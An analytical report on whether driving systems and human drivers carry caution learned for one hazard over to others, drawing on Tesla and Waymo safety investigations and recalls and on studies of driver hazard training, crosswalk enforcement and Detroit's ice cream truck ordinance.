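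Waymo announced no change to its software in its statement. NHTSA asked the company how its cars identify school zones, how they detect and classify children and groups of children, and what it had changed or planned to change. Waymo replied, but the public copy omits its answers. The kind of change would matter because a lower speed inside mapped school zones would not help children near an ice cream truck on an ordinary street, while a lower speed beside stopped vehicles with children around them would help in both places.

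### Crash scenes with and without flashing lights

Tesla's Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark, but the scenes had markings such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

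By June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002), it had identified 16 such crashes. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 60 mph a car covers about 215 metres in that time, more than twice what an attentive driver needs to stop. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

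In September 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and slow the car. NHTSA asked the following month why Tesla had made the change without a recall. The feature is an example of special-case caution because it depends on flashing lights, which often accompany the danger. The danger itself is a stationary vehicle or a person on foot in a lane of fast-moving traffic.

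Responding to flashing lights does not directly help a system with a broken-down lorry that has none, and a feature limited to darkness would not help with a fire engine at noon. The feature's training might help indirectly if it also taught the system about stopped vehicles in general, but Tesla has published no test of that. The closest experiment, in which Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced an emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, suggests otherwise.

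Scenes without emergency lights also account for many crashes. When NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024, it counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla using Autopilot struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The 16 emergency-scene crashes from 2022 equal about 8% of the 211. The two counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but even a perfect response to emergency lights would probably have prevented only a small share of the frontal crashes.

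Tesla's recall of December 2023, which covered about two million cars, took a broader approach by strengthening the alerts and checks meant to keep drivers attentive. An attentive driver can deal with a fire engine, a lorry or a fallen tree, so in principle this remedy carries over to hazards that nobody listed. But it does not make the software better at recognising what is ahead. NHTSA opened a review of the recall as soon as it closed EA22002, partly because cars with the update had crashed and partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them.

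Flashing lights can also make a vehicle harder for software to detect. In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues tested four object detectors and seven commercial driver-assistance systems around emergency lights. An object detector gives each object a confidence score and ignores anything below a threshold. The researchers found that the lights made the scores rise and fall, sometimes below the threshold, so a detector could repeatedly lose the vehicle and find it again. Their own software, used with two of the detectors, raised the lowest confidence scores by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study doesn't establish that this effect caused any of the Tesla crashes, but it does give a good reason to train a separate response to the lights, because a car that slows for flashing lights can still react when its detector has lost the vehicle.

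Police officers also direct traffic on foot, so detecting a police car's flashing lights is not enough. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for officers' hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That description suggests that the cars recognised a reason to stop and then moved off too soon, much as they did around school buses.

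The right response to police vehicles depends on what they are doing. Rivers also describes a Waymo car that came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which police vehicles drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked its way. Drivers should normally slow down and leave room when they pass a police car parked at the roadside, but they should not pass a rolling roadblock at all. A system that had learned to pass police cars carefully would therefore respond wrongly to the roadblock, even if it were more confident that the vehicles ahead were police cars.

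### Closed freeway lanes

The roadblock incident came at the end of a series of problems on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction.

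Waymo attributes the defect to failing to recognise the zone, to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or to both. It doesn't say which applied to each of the seven cars, or what the other hazards were. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes. The car may have driven between the cones to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger's account can't confirm why it did so.

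A car that fails to recognise a closed lane needs better perception, but one that recognises the closure and still enters, because it gives more weight to avoiding another vehicle, needs different priorities. The school bus recall had a cause similar to the second case, since the software could put not impeding other vehicles above staying stopped.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. On 17 June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) still described the remedy as under development, but Waymo had begun installing new software the day before. It finished on 29 June, four days after its cars had started returning to freeways. The remedy had several parts:

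- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in such a zone.
- Waymo does more to keep cars away from planned construction, and remote assistance can do more if a car enters anyway.

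Slowing down on suspicion is the most promising part for transfer, because the car doesn't have to be certain what it has found. It could help with an unusual arrangement of cones or a half-covered sign. But the car still has to suspect construction. The improved response to emergency vehicles also depends on suspected construction, and a rolling roadblock on an open freeway might never meet that condition. Waymo doesn't explain why it linked the two. Police cars are common at roadworks, so the condition may reflect the incidents its engineers were studying.

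The remedy did not solve the problem even for closed lanes. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, which is its remedy for now, and had filed another recall by 21 November (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

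The recall reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The similar totals don't show that the June software had no effect, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its fleet had grown by autumn, and the number of closed lanes its cars encountered in either period is not public. The spring list may also be incomplete, because Waymo mentions "other events" that it doesn't describe. The autumn incidents do show that the improved recognition and new priorities still failed often enough for Waymo to withdraw the cars.

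The 24 incidents are also not all independent. Fifteen happened on just three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a single confusing set of cones can produce seven incidents in a day. A developer who reproduces one failure may therefore be able to explain many, but the incidents amount to far fewer than 24 separate tests of how the cars handle different closures.

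### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

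The system therefore recognized the hazard and responded with a form of caution. Slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards because it gives the driver more time and makes any collision less severe. It helps much less with deep water, where the danger comes from entering at all. A system with a strong tendency to slow for anything unusual could do well in most of the tests described earlier and still drive into a flood. The transfer found in *OnCue* is therefore less reassuring, because slowing was always the right response there.

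Waymo's report doesn't explain why the car kept going. The defect concerns higher-speed roads, where stopping in a lane is also risky, so the software may have favored continuing. It may also have rated the water as more likely to be shallow than deep. Depth is often hard to judge from the surface, and a person can make the same mistake. But driving into deep water is much worse than stopping for a shallow puddle. If it were 100 times as bad (an invented figure), a car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1%. A planner that stops only when deep water is more likely than shallow will enter far too many floods.

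The immediate fix did not change this decision. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* quotes the company as saying it was working on additional software safeguards. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. No final remedy was public by the end of November, when Rivers compared the withdrawal from freeways with the restrictions in the flood recall.

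Keeping cars away from a danger works even if the software never learns to recognize it, and a car kept off the road in a storm avoids fallen branches and failed traffic lights as well as floods. But this approach requires knowing in advance where the danger will be. Weather forecasts and maps of low-lying roads make that possible for many floods, though not for a burst water main on a dry day. An ice cream truck's location is even harder to predict, because it can stop on almost any residential street.

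### How far the fixes reach

These cases involve different failures, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

| Case | Apparent failure | Change | Where the change could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla at emergency scenes | Hazard missed, or acted on too late | Slowing for emergency lights; later, stronger driver alerts | Dark scenes with lights; any hazard, if the driver reacts |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Signs not recognised | Better recognition and slowing when unsure | Other freeway construction zones |
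| Bay Area cones | Zone not recognised, or another hazard given priority | The same software, with new priorities | Other freeway construction zones |
| San Antonio flood | Water recognised, response too weak | Limits on where and when cars drive | Roads and weather covered by the limits |
| Santa Monica | Possibly too little caution before the child appeared | None announced | Unknown |

More varied examples may help a system that doesn't recognise a hazard, and some of what it learns may carry over to hazards that look similar. Further examples for the perception software wouldn't help if the system recognises the hazard but responds too weakly, as in Cercola and colleagues' experiment. A conflict between goals can be the hardest failure to anticipate, because each goal may be reasonable by itself. Caution around ice cream trucks would be one more goal, which the system might override to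 clear the way for an ambulance.

The Santa Monica case doesn't fit any of these neatly. The car recognised the child and braked hard. If the car failed, it was in not treating the queue, the time of day and the school as evidence of a child it could not yet see. An ice cream truck calls for the same inference. The kind of extra care that Cruise's cars may have lacked would start only after the software had detected a child.

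Federal incident records are poor evidence about this kind of advance caution. The Santa Monica car's speed became public because a girl ran out. If she had stayed in her seat, the car would still have passed at 17 mph, but NHTSA's files would have no record of it. They would also have no record of a car that slowed to 10 mph and stopped easily for a running child, because there would have been no collision to report.

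They also don't show how often the cars met each situation. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a much worse result from 100 closures than from 100,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had driven through a school zone, but that answer and others are missing from the public copy. Rivers cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but overall figures like this don't provide the missing counts.

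Even if complete exposure data showed that Waymo's cars reliably slow down beside ice cream trucks, researchers could not tell from the data alone whether the cars were carrying over caution learned in other situations, following a written rule or applying training on ice cream trucks.

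## Whether caution transfers in human drivers

Human drivers also have to apply what they learn about one hazard to others. Researchers have trained some new drivers to expect hidden hazards and compared them with untrained new drivers in situations unlike those in the training. This comparison measures transfer, which few studies of driving software do. A crosswalk campaign in Michigan and a trial with ice cream trucks in Detroit also changed how people drove, but it is harder to tell whether caution transferred in those cases.

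### Teaching new drivers where hazards hide

Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher's *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior* tested a computer course called Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT). The course showed ten traffic scenes, mostly from above. Learners dragged red circles to places that a driver should keep watching and yellow ovals to places that could hide a threat. In one scene, a truck has stopped at the roadside just before a crosswalk, which creates almost the same danger as an ice cream truck. The right answer is a yellow oval in front of the truck, where a pedestrian could be out of sight, and a red circle just left of the truck's front edge. The course then explained what the truck hides and who might be there.

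The researchers randomly assigned 24 high school students with learner's permits to the course or to no training, and analysed results for 11 in each group. The students drove a simulator built around a real car while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Nobody stepped out from behind the truck, so the test measured anticipation, not reactions. Trained students looked at the place where a hazard could be hidden 53.2% of the time, and untrained students did so 29.6% of the time.

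The course might only have taught students to look around more. To check this, Pradhan and colleagues compared how often students looked to the right when there was a possible hazard on that side with how often they did so on ordinary stretches of road.

| Group | Possible hazard on the right | Ordinary stretches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 57.4% | 24.7% | 32.7 points |
| Untrained | 37.1% | 18.2% | 18.9 points |

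The trained students looked to the right slightly more everywhere, but most of the increase was in scenes where it could help. Comparing the two kinds of scene is like checking whether a car that slows for an ice cream truck also slows for an empty parked van. However, the evidence that the course made looking more selective is weak. Pradhan and colleagues call the 13.8-point gap between the two increases marginally significant, but their test statistic implies that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

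Ordinary driving experience also seems to teach some anticipation. In an earlier simulator study that the paper describes, learners aged 16 and 17 showed signs of recognising a possible hazard 35.1% of the time, compared with 50.3% for drivers aged 18 to 26 and 66.2% for the most experienced group, aged 60 to 75.

### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement in situations similar to those in training, and far transfer is improvement in dissimilar ones. A driver who has practised with the truck at the crosswalk shows near transfer by checking for people in front of a stopped bus, and far transfer by also checking for a car hidden by a hedge at a junction. Transfer from a school bus to an ice cream truck is probably nearer than it first appears, because the driver has to look in the same place.

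EHS Today's *Younger Drivers May Benefit From Training that Targets Hazard Anticipation* (2010) reports that the RAPT researchers tested both kinds of transfer on real roads. Twelve drivers aged 18 to 21 took a nine-scene version of the course, which lasted about an hour, and another twelve did not. All 24 then drove 16 miles on local roads wearing eye trackers, with an instructor beside them who could brake. The researchers had picked out places on the route with potential hazards, some similar to the scenes in the course and some not.

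Trained drivers looked at the relevant places 64.4% of the time, compared with 37.4% for untrained drivers. EHS Today describes the effect in dissimilar situations as large and significant but doesn't give separate percentages for near and far transfer, so it is unclear how much the benefit shrank in less familiar scenes. Most simulator tests of related courses have found gains in both near and far transfer.

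This is better evidence of transfer than almost any available for driving software, but it only shows where drivers looked. A driver can check the front edge of a truck and still pass it too fast to stop. The researchers tested the drivers soon after the course, and Fisher said it remained to be seen whether the effect would last or reduce crashes.

### Crashes in the first year of driving

Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, tested whether the course affected crashes. They recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at one of six California licensing offices. Each office alternated weekly between giving the course and giving only its opening test. The researchers then followed the drivers' records for a year.

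The trainees learned the material, identifying an average of 2.0 of nine hazards before the course and 6.8 after it. However, the second test used the same scenes as the first, and the untrained group did not take it. The table shows crashes per 100 drivers over the following year.

| Drivers | Age | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Male | 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Male | 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
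| Female | 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Female | 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Female | 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The training had no overall effect on crashes. Trained males had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained males, while trained females had 10.7% more than untrained ones. The difference among females could easily be chance. Thomas and colleagues had planned to compare the sexes, which makes the result for males more credible than one found by searching many subgroups. But nothing in the course explains why it would help only males, or only those aged 17 and 18. Drivers' scores on the hazard test also didn't predict their crashes.

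The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of police reports that links 43.6% of young drivers' crashes to poor visual scanning. If the course prevented a quarter of those, total crashes would fall by about 11%. The rates in the table imply roughly 460 crashes in all, so an 11% fall would mean about 25 fewer in the trained group. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 21 between groups of this size. The Transportation Research Board's *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens* describes a later NHTSA project to replicate the California study.

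### Enforcement at crosswalks in Ann Arbor

In *The Effects of High Visibility Enforcement on Driver Compliance*, Van Houten, Oh and Dixon (2018) tested whether enforcement at some crosswalks in Ann Arbor, Michigan, would change how people drove at others. They chose 12 crosswalks without traffic lights or stop signs and randomly picked six for enforcement. At those six, plain-clothes officers stepped into the road, and other officers pulled over drivers who had enough distance to stop but didn't. Police carried out five two-week rounds of enforcement between June 2017 and June 2018 and issued 1,658 warnings and 844 citations.

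The researchers measured whether drivers stopped by having an assistant stand with one foot in the crosswalk. The table also gives results from an earlier programme in Gainesville, Florida, on which they modelled the study.

| City | Crosswalks | Drivers who stopped, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor | With enforcement | 28.5% | 65.2% |
| Ann Arbor | Without enforcement | 34.2% | 53.0% |
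| Gainesville | With enforcement | 32% | 62% |
| Gainesville | Without enforcement | 37% | 59% |

In Ann Arbor, the share of drivers who stopped rose about half as much at crosswalks without enforcement as at those with it. Some of this rise may be transfer, since a driver who gets a ticket at one crosswalk may become more careful at the next. But some may also be due to publicity, which reached drivers across the city. Eight roadside signs displayed the percentage of drivers who had stopped the previous week and the record so far. Schools sent flyers to parents, and the city spent about $55,000 on television advertising. Late in the study, some of the crosswalks without enforcement also got signs in the road telling drivers to stop.

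The timing suggests that publicity mattered. Stopping rose markedly at two of the six crosswalks without enforcement when the roadside signs went up, and two of the crosswalks with enforcement had shown little or no improvement until the signs appeared. Van Houten and colleagues argue that if drivers had responded only to the police, the effect would probably have been limited to the crosswalks with enforcement. To isolate transfer, the researchers would have needed either to run the enforcement without publicity or to know which drivers had received tickets and how they behaved elsewhere.

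Even if transfer explained the whole rise, it would be an easy kind of transfer, because drivers had to do the same thing for a pedestrian in plain view at another marked crosswalk. That is closer to stopping for a different make of school bus than to slowing for an ice cream truck.

### Detroit's ice cream truck ordinance

Detroit tested a rule for ice cream trucks in 1976 and 1977 (Cleven and Blomberg, 2007, *A Compendium of NHTSA's Pedestrian and Bicyclist Traffic Safety Research Projects*). Vendors had to turn on flashing lights and extend a swing arm when they stopped to sell, and drivers had to stop before passing. The ordinance took full effect on 10 June 1976.

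| Measure | Before | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed beside a vending truck | 28.10 mph | 15.65 mph | 15.79 mph |
| Child pedestrian crashes near trucks, July to October 1976 | 19.67 a year | 9 | Not applicable |
| Child pedestrian crashes near trucks, 1977 | 48.67 a year | Not applicable | 11 |

The crash figures for earlier years are three-year averages for the matching period. Crashes fell by 54% in 1976 and 77% in 1977, far more than chance would explain. Because speeds also fell, the ordinance was plausibly responsible. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from the earlier speed and 11 from the later one. But Cleven and Blomberg mention no comparison city and don't report how many trucks were operating. If the cost of the equipment drove some vendors out of business, that would also have reduced crashes.

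The speed before the ordinance is the most useful figure on transfer. Detroit's drivers passed vending ice cream trucks at an average of 28 mph, although many would have known to stop for school buses. They may have slowed somewhat from their usual speed, which isn't in the summary, but not enough to protect a child who ran out.

The later speed is harder to interpret. The trucks now had cues similar to a school bus's, so drivers may have carried over a habit of stopping for flashing lights and an extended arm, or they may have learned the new rule separately. Testing the equipment in a city without the rule would distinguish these explanations. A 1975 project came close to such a test by putting flashing signals with a child's silhouette on ice cream trucks. It tested nine road safety measures and found changes in 17 of the 30 kinds of behaviour it tracked, but Cleven and Blomberg don't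 say what the truck signals contributed.

Lawmakers addressed ice cream trucks directly rather than relying on drivers to extend their caution from school buses. NHTSA's research programme sorted pedestrian crashes into types and developed measures for each, including separate model regulations for ice cream trucks and school buses. The ice cream truck rule requires drivers to stop so that they can see a child who darts out, whether or not they had thought of the danger. Detroit still requires ice cream trucks operating in the street to have a stop sign and flashing lights. *The Epidemic of Pediatric Traffic Injuries in South Florida* found that 3 of 29 child pedestrian injuries had occurred near ice cream trucks and recommended fitting the trucks with extending stop signs.

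### How often people pass stopped school buses

Human drivers often fail to show caution even in the special case of a stopped school bus. They illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year nationally, or more than 230,000 times per school day in a 180-day school year. Austin's yearly total of just over 7,000 is about one illegal pass per bus every 13 school days, though the true rate may be higher, judging by the district's citations early in the 2025–26 school year.

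These figures don't show what share of drivers who meet a stopped bus pass it illegally. That share is probably small, because a bus stops many times a day and, judging by the Austin figures, can go days without a violation. In Ann Arbor, by contrast, about seven in ten drivers failed to stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk before the campaign, although the law required them to. The comparison is rough because the cities and methods differ, but it suggests that people's caution around school buses depends heavily on the bus and its signals. A driving system that only matched people could therefore stop for most school buses and still drive carelessly around children elsewhere, so outperforming human drivers around school buses, as Waymo claims to do, is a limited standard.

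Human habits also affect what software learns by imitation. Recordings from Ann Arbor before the campaign would mostly have shown drivers driving past waiting pedestrians, and recordings from Detroit before the ordinance would have shown drivers passing ice cream trucks at 28 mph. A model that accurately copied the drivers in either city would have learned too little caution.

### Using these designs on driving software

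Developers could copy much of the RAPT design by measuring transfer separately in similar and dissimilar scenes chosen beforehand, and by using hazards that never appear. If nobody comes out from behind a truck, the model can do well only by slowing down or leaving more room in advance. Testing on ordinary stretches of road would show whether the model had become slower everywhere.

Eye tracking has no good equivalent for a driving system, because its cameras can cover every direction at once and there is no glance to record. Researchers could examine which parts of the image influence the model, but Cercola and colleagues found that a model can represent an obstacle internally and still plan a path that hits it. Speed and distance from the truck would be better measures of caution.

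Twelve trained students count as twelve learners in a sample, but all the cars running the same software count as one, even if there are a thousand of them, so developers could enlarge the sample only by repeating the training.

Software also can't be expected to learn as much from ten scenes as the students did. The students already knew that people cross in front of trucks and that trucks block the view, so the course may mainly have prompted them to use that knowledge. The course also explained the reason for each answer, which recordings of driving do not. A vision-language-action model may have similar knowledge from pretraining but not act on it.

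Ann Arbor's campaign relied on tickets and public feedback, which don't directly change a car's software. In Gainesville, drivers continued to stop more often in the four years after the programme, although police reported no further special enforcement. Van Houten and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied one another. Cars with fixed software can't copy other drivers, though a developer could train a later version on recordings of the improved driving.

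Detroit's speed measurements would be the easiest to repeat with driverless cars. Researchers could use radar to measure how fast the cars pass ice cream trucks and empty parked vans, and they wouldn't need access to the software. This would show whether the cars are more careful around the trucks, but not whether training on school buses caused this.
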